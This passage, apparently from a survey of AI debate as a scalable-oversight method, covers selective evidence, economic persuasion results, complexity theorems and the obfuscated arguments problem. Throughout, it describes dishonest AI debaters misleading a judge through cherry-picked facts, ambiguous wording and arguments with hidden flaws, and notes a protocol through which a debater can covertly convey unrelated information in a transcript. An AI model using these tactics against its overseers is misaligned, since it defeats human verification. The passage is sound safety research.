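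Such an objection uses up one statement from each side. But as with the machine, the dishonest debater may have nothing better to say, so it loses nothing useful in the exchange. It gains even more if the honest debater needs several statements to show the fix. An honest debater that needs three statements to make its case and four to answer each of two objections needs eleven in total. If it has only ten, it loses, even though it is right and knows the answer to both objections.

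### Testing a debate by swapping the speakers

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for an advantage to speaking last as a warning sign. If both answers lie between *low* and *high*, the debater who speaks second earns |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, even if its answer is less accurate. An experimenter can measure how much the order matters by repeating the debate with the speakers swapped. If it matters a great deal, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

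This is because every answer between *low* and *high* is optimal. Even if the truth lies in the middle, a debater may choose either end and be wrong by half the width of the interval. In the unstable debate with ten features, *low* is below 0.10 and *high* is above 0.91, so some optimal answer must be wrong by at least 0.4. The right answer in that debate is 0 because ten is even, so a debater who answers *high* is wrong by more than 0.91.

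A debate can pass this test and still leave the judge far from the truth. In the machine example, the judge ends at 1/4 whichever debater speaks last, because neither can gain by replying to the other. *Low* and *high* are therefore both 1/4, but the answer is wrong by 3/4. The version of the odd-number question that leaves the judge at ½ also passes.

Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that speaking in turn can bias the judge towards the second speaker. For this reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has both debaters write each round's arguments at the same time and then swaps their order. This is a sensible way to make the contest fairer, but it removes the advantage of the last word without supplying any missing evidence, so an experimenter who always uses it also loses the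 warning sign.

### Adding up independent evidence

The questions about the machine and the odd number are hard partly because the meaning of each feature depends on the others. Kovařík and Carey also consider independent evidence, where each fact counts for the same amount whatever else the judge has seen. Pros and cons are often roughly like this, as are survey answers from unconnected people.

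Such evidence is easiest to add up as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% probability of yes, positive numbers favour yes and negative numbers favour no. By Bayes' rule, each independent fact adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so each debater shows its strongest facts, and the order doesn't matter. In the only equilibrium, both debaters answer with the probability the judge will reach once each side has shown its best *N* facts.

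Suppose ten facts favour yes and each adds 0.5 to the judge's log-odds for yes, while two facts favour no and each subtracts 2. The judge starts at 50%. After seeing all twelve facts, the judge would have log-odds of 5 − 4 = 1, or a belief of about 73% in yes. The table gives the judge's belief after debates of different lengths. A debater who runs out of useful facts names irrelevant ones.

| Facts each side may show | Final log-odds | Judge's belief in yes |
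|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | +1 | 73% |

After each side has shown two facts, the judge is almost certain of the wrong answer. It would have done better with no debate, and it gives the correct answer a probability below 50% through the first seven rounds. A short debate compares each side's best few facts, but the truth depends on all the facts. The short comparison matches the full one only if the facts not yet shown on each side roughly cancel out. In this example, the yes side still has eight facts worth 4 in total after two rounds, and the no side has none.

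Knowing how many facts exist would help the judge. If the debaters show their strongest facts first, none of the yes side's remaining facts can be worth more than the 0.5 it has just shown. A judge who knows that there are twelve relevant facts can work out after two rounds that the other eight could raise the log-odds by at most 4, to +1. The full evidence therefore supports a probability of at most 73%, but that probability might be close to zero, because the judge can't yet rule out that the no side has more facts worth 2. In the third round, the no side has to name something irrelevant, so the judge can tell that it has run out of facts. The seven facts still unseen must then favour yes, so the full evidence supports a probability between 8% and 73%.

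The same reasoning can show that continuing a debate is pointless. Suppose the debaters have answered 1 and 0, each may show six facts, and two rounds have passed. If the judge's log-odds are −3 and the yes side could add at most 2, the judge would stay below 50% and can stop without changing the winner. Stopping early saves time but doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) treats the rule for picking the winner as something to design before the debate begins. In its example, a politician listens to two economists, each of whom can always cite at least four supporting cases, so the politician learns nothing when each side cites four. In the debate with twelve facts, a judge who asked each side for one or two relevant facts would also learn nothing from the number supplied, but a judge who asked for three would learn that one side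 had only two. A good rule requires something that the side in the right can supply more easily, but a judge has to know the subject fairly well to think of such a rule.

### When a short debate is enough

Kovařík and Carey also give a condition under which a debate gets close to the truth long before anyone has revealed everything. The condition is that changing the first feature moves the answer by at most *L*/2, changing the second by at most *L*/4, changing the third by at most *L*/8 and so on. In mathematical terms, *f* is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L*.

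This version of the debate also reveals features gradually. Each statement gives one binary digit of one feature, which halves the range of values it could have, much as learning someone's city narrows down their address. An honest debater can reveal a digit of feature 1, then one digit each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After 1 + 2 + … + *n* such statements, the judge's belief is within

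*L*(*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1)

of the truth, whatever the opponent has revealed. That is about 0.11*L* after 15 statements and 0.006*L* after 55. For long debates, Kovařík and Carey use the simpler limit *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With 100 statements per side, this is about a thousandth of *L*.

The price of a house might roughly satisfy this condition, because the house's size and location account for most of the price and no hidden detail is likely to change it tenfold. The safety of the machine doesn't satisfy it in any useful way, since each of the five parts can change the answer from 1 to 0. The condition may therefore fail for many questions that matter in AI safety. For example, one line among thousands can decide whether a program contains a security hole. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates satisfy the condition.

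### A judge who allows for selection

So far the judge has taken the evidence at face value. A more sophisticated judge would consider why each debater chose its facts.

For the machine, it isn't enough to ask this about one side. Of the 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts, 16 have at least three working parts, and only one of these has all five working. A debater who picks which parts to show can show three working parts in any of those 16 cases. A judge who takes this into account gives a probability of 1/16 that the machine is safe, which is further from the truth than the naive judge's 1/4.

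The judge also has to ask why the opponent talked about the casing. An opponent who knew of a broken part would have shown it and won. If the judge is sure of this, the opponent's failure to show one proves that all five parts work, and three statements are enough to settle the question correctly. Michael and colleagues expect that as debaters become more skilled and judges learn how skilled the debaters are, judges will increasingly be able to treat a lack of refutation as proof.

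How much the opponent's failure to show a broken part proves depends on the opponent's skill, as with Alice's failure to name a factor of 91. If the opponent would find and show a broken part 90% of the time when one existed, its failure to do so would raise the judge's belief that the machine is safe from 1/16 to just 40%. At 99%, the belief would rise to 87%. A judge who overestimates the opponent will therefore accept unsafe machines, an error the naive judge never made.

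The judge could instead ask the debaters to argue about whether one of them selected evidence unfairly. Kovařík and Carey mention this option but warn that this debate might be even harder to judge than the original question.

### What economists found about rival parties

Economists have studied the same problem with companies, litigants and lobbyists in place of AI systems. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between parties who can supply verifiable information reveals everything relevant.

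A well-informed and strategically sophisticated decisionmaker may not need competition between interested parties to learn the truth. Suppose a seller can prove which of five quality grades its product has, and buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. A seller with a top-grade product will prove its grade. Buyers then know that a silent seller has the second grade at best, so a seller with a second-grade product does better to prove its grade too. The same reasoning continues down to the lowest grade.

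A naive decisionmaker draws no conclusions from silence, so it needs help from a rival party. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can lead such a decisionmaker to the right decision if both parties know the same facts, both can prove the facts that matter, and one of them always wants the decision that the full evidence supports. Whenever the decisionmaker is about to choose wrongly, that party has a reason to present the missing evidence and the means to do so. If the parties' interests are not sufficiently opposed, competition is generally not enough.

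*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) identifies how much each party must be able to reveal for competition to bring out all the available evidence. A situation is Blackwell-connected if each party, whatever the others reveal, can add to it alone to produce any more informative result that all of them could produce together. If this holds, and at least two parties have access to the same evidence and strictly opposed interests, they reveal as much as possible in every equilibrium in which no party randomizes. If they were holding something back, one of them would gain from releasing it and could do so alone.

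A limit on how much each party can reveal breaks this condition. In one example, one firm sells genetically modified food and another sells unmodified food. Both can investigate whether the modification is safe, and uncertainty hurts the first firm while slightly helping the second. If either firm could settle the question alone, the first would. But if each can do only limited research, the first does all it can, the second does none, and consumers never get the evidence the second could have added. The debate about the machine fails for the same reason. The two debaters have six statements between them, enough to show all five parts, but only one debater wants the judge to see the parts.

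Restrictions on subject matter can do even more harm. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies that can each reveal only how well its own drug works. If neither reveals its results, each sells to 25% of consumers. If only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both do, each gets 34%. Both companies would gain if both revealed, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. The outcome changes if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug, because each would then want to do so. Debaters who are allowed to present evidence about both answers avoid this problem. A zero-sum reward alone would not solve it. If each company cared only about its lead over its rival, both would still stay silent, because revealing alone would put a company 20 points behind. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also identifies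 settings in which adding competitors leads everyone to reveal less and leaves the decisionmaker worse off.

### Which of these conditions AI debate meets

AI debate fits the condition of opposed interests well because its reward is zero-sum. When a judge is about to pick the wrong answer over the right one, the debater defending the right answer has an incentive to prevent it. Two copies of the same model also have roughly the same information, so they nearly meet the requirement that both sides be equally informed.

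The other conditions are harder to meet. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can obscure the evidence with many useless messages, because the decisionmaker can process every message without effort. AI debate exists because the judge can't do this. Debate limits the debaters' statements to stay practical, and this limit makes selective evidence effective. If the judge could read and understand all the relevant evidence, either debater could hand it over, and the problems in feature debate would disappear.

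Many AI debates also lack evidence that the judge can verify. A judge can check a quote against a text, but can't easily check whether a proof strategy is promising or an experiment was well designed.

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica study a setting somewhat closer to AI debate, in which each party sees its results privately and can withhold them. They again find that strictly opposed parties reveal everything, provided that their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the decisionmaker's beliefs. (If a party's payoff is linear in those beliefs, more information doesn't change its average payoff, so it has no reason to seek any.) However, their decisionmaker sees which investigations each party ran and can therefore tell when a result is missing. An AI judge usually sees only what a debater chose to write and doesn't know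 what else the debater considered.

### Claims about evidence that nobody has shown

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, offer a more hopeful result for judges who can verify little. They studied an uninformed decisionmaker who hears from several informed speakers, who can prove only some of what they say. If the decisionmaker knows that the speakers want different decisions, surprisingly little proof is enough to reach the right conclusion, because some speaker will always have a reason to correct a mistaken one. The decisionmaker needs to know hardly anything else about the speakers' preferences or strategies.

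Feature debate can't take advantage of this because its debaters can only reveal features. They can't make a general claim and challenge the opponent to refute it. If they could, Alice would say that all five parts of the machine work, and Bob would have to name one that doesn't. The judge would check only that part. If Bob named a working part or none at all, Alice would win. One check would settle the question, whereas three true revelations left the probability at 1/4.

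Kovařík and Carey consider claims of this kind critical to the success of debate. They imagine two debaters arguing over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can look at only one pixel. One says a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further claims about the picture, until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge can check.

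A debate that allows such claims also allows false ones, so the judge depends on the opponent to find the errors. Bob can do this for the machine because it has only five parts and he knows the state of each. If Alice's claim rested on a thousand steps of reasoning, he might be sure it was false but be unable to tell the judge which step to check.

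## False arguments that are too costly to refute

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about how much debate can settle under perfect play. The theorem uses three classes of problem from the theory of computation.

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.
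- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The judge in the theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm, so on its own it can solve problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can handle NP, because she can supply a proof for it to check. Further turns let Bob object to the proof, Alice answer the objection, and so on. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and finding the outcome of some simulations that run for exponentially many steps.

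### Counting primes by checking one number

Suppose Alice says that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the lower and upper halves |
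|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 | |

After six halvings, the debaters disagree only about whether 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, so Bob wins. If Alice had said 18, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

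For all numbers of up to 300 digits, the debate would take about 1,000 halvings. The judge would still only add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. Bob's task is much harder, because he has to know which half contains the false count. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2^*n* takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. When *n* is 1,000, that is more than 10^150 steps, which no computer could perform.

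The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs on the last step. Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Debates about physics puzzles

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020). The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but confuse most people. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One expert defended the right answer honestly, and another defended a wrong answer by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

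Debates in free-form text did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then made the debaters break their arguments into short claims and debate one disputed claim at a time, much as in the prime-counting game.

This exposed a problem with ambiguous language. "The displacement of the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning protected the claim under attack. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument will come under attack, so it can't choose its meaning to suit. (Human debaters had to approximate this, for example by bringing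 in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate.)

Cross-examination did not help with very long arguments. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a small mistake somewhere and win, even though the honest debater knew the conclusion was false.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a false argument has a flaw that would take the opponent too much work to find. Buhl and colleagues define an obfuscated argument as one whose flaw would take either debater too much work to find. Cross-examination is then useless, because a dishonest debater can't reveal where a flaw is if it doesn't know.

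The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, chosen to be extremely hard to find. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until he found a factor.

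Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims: *A* is true, and if *A* is true then *F* is true. Exactly one of these is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if it isn't. A debater who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which claim to attack. Alice can then split each claim into two more in a similar way, still with only one false claim among them. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

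A judge who checks 50 of the 1,024 claims at random has only a 5% chance of finding the false one, and will usually see 50 true claims, just as in a sound argument. The debaters' behaviour doesn't help either. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, one debater says that it is probably free of errors, and the other says that it probably contains an error but can't say where.

The judge can't make the comparison faithful by either accepting or rejecting every argument in which Bob can't identify a flaw. If it accepts them, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If it rejects them, Bob can defeat a long, sound argument by claiming that it has a flaw he can't find.

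Bob might instead try to convince the judge that Alice's argument is suspicious. This could work for RSA-2048, because Bob can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The physics arguments worried them more, because experts often distrust an approach for reasons they can't explain to a layperson, such as having seen similar approaches become messy. Honest arguments also looked long and fragile. The team had written out less than half of two such arguments, and each already had about 30 parts. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a part to side with the honest debater.

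Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. The evidence is informal, since they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. But the logical method for constructing such arguments doesn't depend on physics.

They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the conclusion is false, either because the argument is short or because a false conclusion would require many flaws. For instance, if a false conclusion required at least 100 of the 1,024 claims to be false, 50 random checks would find a false claim more than 99% of the time. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, a version of NP in which the judge may use randomness. This removes much of debate's appeal, because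 the debaters could instead write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate people check every step.

### If every bad argument has a rebuttal

Abram Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argues that debate might work without breaking arguments into steps a person can check. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad. Defeaters can be bad too, so the assumption also applies to them. The judge can then assess each new statement on its merits and rely on the other debater to expose anything misleading.

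Demski proposes rewarding each statement separately. A debater gains 1 point if its statement appears to defeat the previous one, but loses 2 points if the opponent then defeats that statement. It can also concede instead of replying. An objection is therefore worthwhile only if it is more than twice as likely to convince the judge as it is to be defeated. If both debaters are honest and the debate is likely enough to continue, neither gains by making a false objection, so honesty is an equilibrium.

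The honest equilibrium may not be the only one. A true argument might also have a reply that wrongly convinces the judge, and that reply might have another, without end. Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that the scheme works only if such replies eventually run out. Demski agreed that otherwise the judge couldn't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and conceded that there was little argument for preferring the new scoring to the usual zero-sum reward.

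Demski's assumption also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a defeater can exist without anyone being able to find it. A prime factor of RSA-2048 would defeat Alice's argument, and the judge could confirm it with one division, but Bob loses because he can't find the factor. Demski would have to assume that a debater with realistic computing power can find the defeater, which is close to the original claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

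### Human judgment as a black box

The judge of the prime-counting game could be a short computer program, but most questions that call for debate, such as whether a contract clause is fair, depend on human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents this judgment as an oracle, which answers a yes-or-no question in one step without showing how it works.

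The task is a set of instructions *M*, which takes *T* steps to carry out and may ask the oracle questions along the way. The right answer is whatever *M* produces when the oracle answers all of these questions. The target criterion is therefore what people would conclude if they had time to judge every step. The debaters may also consult the oracle, which represents their ability to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's own questions to the oracle take up human time.

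Researchers want proofs about debate to relativize, meaning that they hold whatever answers come from the oracle, a black box that the computation can consult. This requirement rules out many methods that need only one AI system. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can establish the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. But his proof rewrites the computation as algebra and evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1. This can be done with a program whose code is known, but not with a person, who can answer only real questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Shamir's theorem is false when the computation may consult an oracle. The theorem for debate still holds, because the judge can ask the oracle about the final step.

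In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) would still prefer to do without an opponent, objecting that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Other researchers have proved that a single prover isn't enough for some computations with an oracle, because the result may depend on all of the oracle's answers and the judge would have to check each one. But Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough for robust computations, whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their most efficient version, which assumes a prover with limited computing power, the judge asks a number of questions proportional to 1/ε.

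They think that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer isn't very meaningful. Asking several people can sometimes add robustness, but some tasks are fragile by nature. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention contracts and laws in which misplaced commas cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Random checks would probably miss such a comma, while an opponent who had read the whole text could point to it.

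### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocols so that the honest debater should need little more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge should need far less.

When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out every step of *M*, including her prediction of each of the oracle's answers.
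2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking the oracle at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's result is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong. Bob can find it by carrying out the *T* steps himself and comparing his results with hers, so Alice can't hide the error. If her result is true and she has followed the instructions, Bob has no false step to name. The honest side therefore always wins. The judge asks no more questions for a billion steps than for a thousand, so a person might judge one disputed sentence of a contract instead of reading all of it.

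The protocol also works when nobody has supplied instructions for solving the problem. Alice first proposes a solution and an argument for it, and *M* becomes a set of instructions for checking them.

### When people give different answers

Two people may disagree about the same sentence, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. The correct answer is now "yes" if *M* would produce "yes" more than two-thirds of the time, and "no" if it would do so less than one-third of the time. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob disputes it. Each step of *M* writes a 1 or a 0, and the debaters go through the steps in order.

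1. Alice states the probability *p̂* that the next digit is 1, given the digits so far. If the step calls for human judgment, this is the share of people she expects to say "yes".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The digit is 1 if the result is at most *p̂*, and 0 otherwise.
3. Bob accepts the step or challenges it.
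4. If he challenges it, the judge puts the question to the oracle many times. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from *p̂* by at least 1/(4*d*), where *d* is 150*K* rounded up, and Alice wins otherwise. (*K* measures how sensitive the task is to small errors.)
5. If Bob never challenges a step, the last digit decides the winner.

The random numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither can adjust its number after seeing the other's. The total is therefore random even if only one debater follows the rules.

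Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review is supposed to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and puts the chance that a person would find it clearly flawed at 3/4. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them agree that it is flawed, and can lose if nearly all of them do, so she has to predict how much people disagree instead of claiming certainty.

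The number *K* comes from a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in the oracle's answers can change the result. If one replaces the oracle with another whose probability of saying "yes" differs by at most δ on every question, the probability that *M* answers "yes" must change by less than *K*δ. In symbols, for any other oracle O′,

sup over *x* of |P[*M*^O(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*^O′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup over *z* of |P[O(*z*) = 1] − P[O′(*z*) = 1]|,

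where *x* is the input to *M* and *z* is a question to the oracle.

The condition matters because Alice could misstate every probability by too little for the judge to detect. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it passes 1,000 separate checks, and it passes each with probability 0.9987. It passes all of them 27% of the time, so the right answer is "no". If Alice raises each probability by 0.001, to 0.9997, the plan passes 74% of the time and the answer becomes "yes". *K* must be at least 469 for this task. The judge would need to detect errors much smaller than 0.001 to keep Alice honest.

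The table shows how the required resources grow, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the amount of memory that *M* uses, and ℓ is the length of a question to the oracle.

| Setting | Each debater's work | Judge's work | Judge's questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, no cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | ℓ log *T* | constant |
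| Varying answers, with cross-examination | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + ℓ log *T* | *K*² |

When the answers vary, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

"Constant" means only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task. The published protocol takes 192*d*² log 100 samples to settle a challenge, which is about 20 million even when *K* is 1. A tighter analysis might reduce this considerably, but the number would still grow with the square of *K*. Debate saves human effort only when *K*² is much smaller than *T*. It wouldn't help with the 1,000 checks, because asking about each one would take far less effort.

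Since the judge overlooks small errors in *p̂*, Alice has some freedom in what she writes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can use this freedom to convey information about an unrelated matter while still winning the debates she should win. Each step may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The verdict is still correct, so this doesn't make the comparison unfaithful, but it matters if the transcript affects what the judge believes about anything else.

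### How much of a debate the judge has to read

The human time a debate takes also depends on how much of the transcript the judge reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and transcript to decide correctly. It again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

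Suppose a circuit of *s* gates can compute the answer, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 for a circuit of a million gates and 33 for a billion.

The judge can't manage with many fewer bits than this. Where the judge looks next can depend on whether the last bit was 0 or 1, so a judge who reads *k* bits can consult fewer than 2^*k* different places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the question's *n* bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit question. If the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time, choosing places at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

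Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to every problem in PSPACE by having Alice also write out the judge's calculations, so that the judge has to check only one of them. The judge then reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*. They conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum, and their method may need more. Their bound is 43 bits if judging the debate takes a circuit with *n*² gates and 63 bits if it takes *n*³ gates, both still tiny compared with a million.

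Unlike reading a bit, deciding whether one sentence of a contract is fair requires a person to understand the sentence and often the passages around it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power or the problem depends on human values. With limited computing power, obfuscated arguments become a problem again, because the judge can't look up the faulty gate if Bob doesn't know which one it is.

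### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) points out that this may be impossible for the problems that matter most. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that solves a problem quickly, while an explanation in steps that people can judge would be as long as the training data.

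An obvious remedy is for Alice to explain only the step that Bob disputes. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps that make sense to an AI system, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Explaining all of them would take a million steps. If Bob first picks one step and Alice explains only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in total.

The protocol works only if Bob knows which step to pick. With RSA-2048, Alice could divide the possible factors into a great many ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no actual factor. At most two of her claims would be false, but Bob would have to search all the ranges to find them, so the protocol would save him no work.

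Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. He could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy claimed that a range contained no factor when it did, Bob could prove it wrong, since he knows the factors. But the copy must be unable to tell the test from the real problem, and Bob must be able to create a problem whose answer he knows. They describe problems based on cryptographic functions for which creating even one example with a known answer is too hard. The copy might also answer that it doesn't know, which would count against Alice only if the test and the real problem were equally difficult.

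The theory also assumes that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that those judgments are correct, although real judges make mistakes. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol addresses obfuscation by relying on arguments whose conclusions still hold when their parts contain small errors.

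## Protocols that rule out fragile arguments

An obfuscated argument wins because Bob can't tell which of its many sub-claims is false, even though he knows that one is. Two newer protocols let him win anyway, both on the principle that an argument should not win if a small error in one of its parts could overturn its conclusion.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a claim in social science. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified. The debaters and judge agree that it is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If Alice counts 66 such papers, she could be wrong about any 16 of them and her conclusion would still hold. If she counts only 50, one mistake is enough to make her conclusion wrong.

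### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of choosing which one to attack. Alice then tries to find an estimate that is wrong.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability *p* that it is. A random draw comes up "true" with probability *p*, and Alice earns a small opening payment if it matches her answer.
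2. Alice says whether *p* is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one affects the others.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, combines these marks into a result for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
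5. Alice receives the result minus *p* if she said "too low", *p* minus the result if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right". Bob receives the negative of this.
6. Alice picks a sub-claim to continue with. Bob's probability for it becomes the new *p*, and the debaters return to step 2.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw in the final payment. A fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, supplies the evidence, so she can't tailor it to the dispute.

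The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each stage, where ρ measures how fragile an argument may be. With ρ = 4 and one round of splitting, the opening payment is 1/16, the round is worth up to 1/4, and the judge's check is worth up to 1.

Suppose Alice again defends the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows the number isn't prime, so he opens with *p* = 0. He then says each claim is 99.9% likely to be true and exactly one is false. Every draw from these probabilities contains one false claim, so the result is always 0, as Bob predicted, and Alice earns nothing.

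Alice now has to pick a range. For simplicity, suppose each range is equally likely to contain the factor and the judge can check one directly. If Alice says 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the factor is. Under the older rules, Bob lost this debate because he couldn't name the false claim, but now he only has to state his uncertainty accurately.

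### Why the argument has to be stable

The payments must also stop Bob from denying a true claim. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support Alice. An honest Bob agrees with her and loses only the opening 1/16. A dishonest Bob avoids that loss by starting with *p* = 0, but Alice says this is too low. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the papers, the result is 1 and he loses 1/4.

If Bob keeps lying, at least 17 of the 66 papers must come out false in every draw, so his probabilities for them can average at most 49/66, or 74%. Alice picks a paper to which he gave a probability of 74% or less, the judge confirms that it supports her, and Bob loses at least 0.26, so he would have done better to be honest.

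This fails if only 50 papers support Alice. Bob then needs just one of them to be false in each draw, so he can give each a 98% chance of being true. He loses only 0.02 from the judge's check, which is less than the 1/16 he would have lost by being honest. His estimate for each paper is nearly right, although his answer to the main question is completely wrong.

Stability rules out such arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability for the main claim, however he connects the sub-claims to each other. The argument with 66 papers is 4-stable, but the one with 50 is only 50-stable because errors of 2% can add up to 100%.

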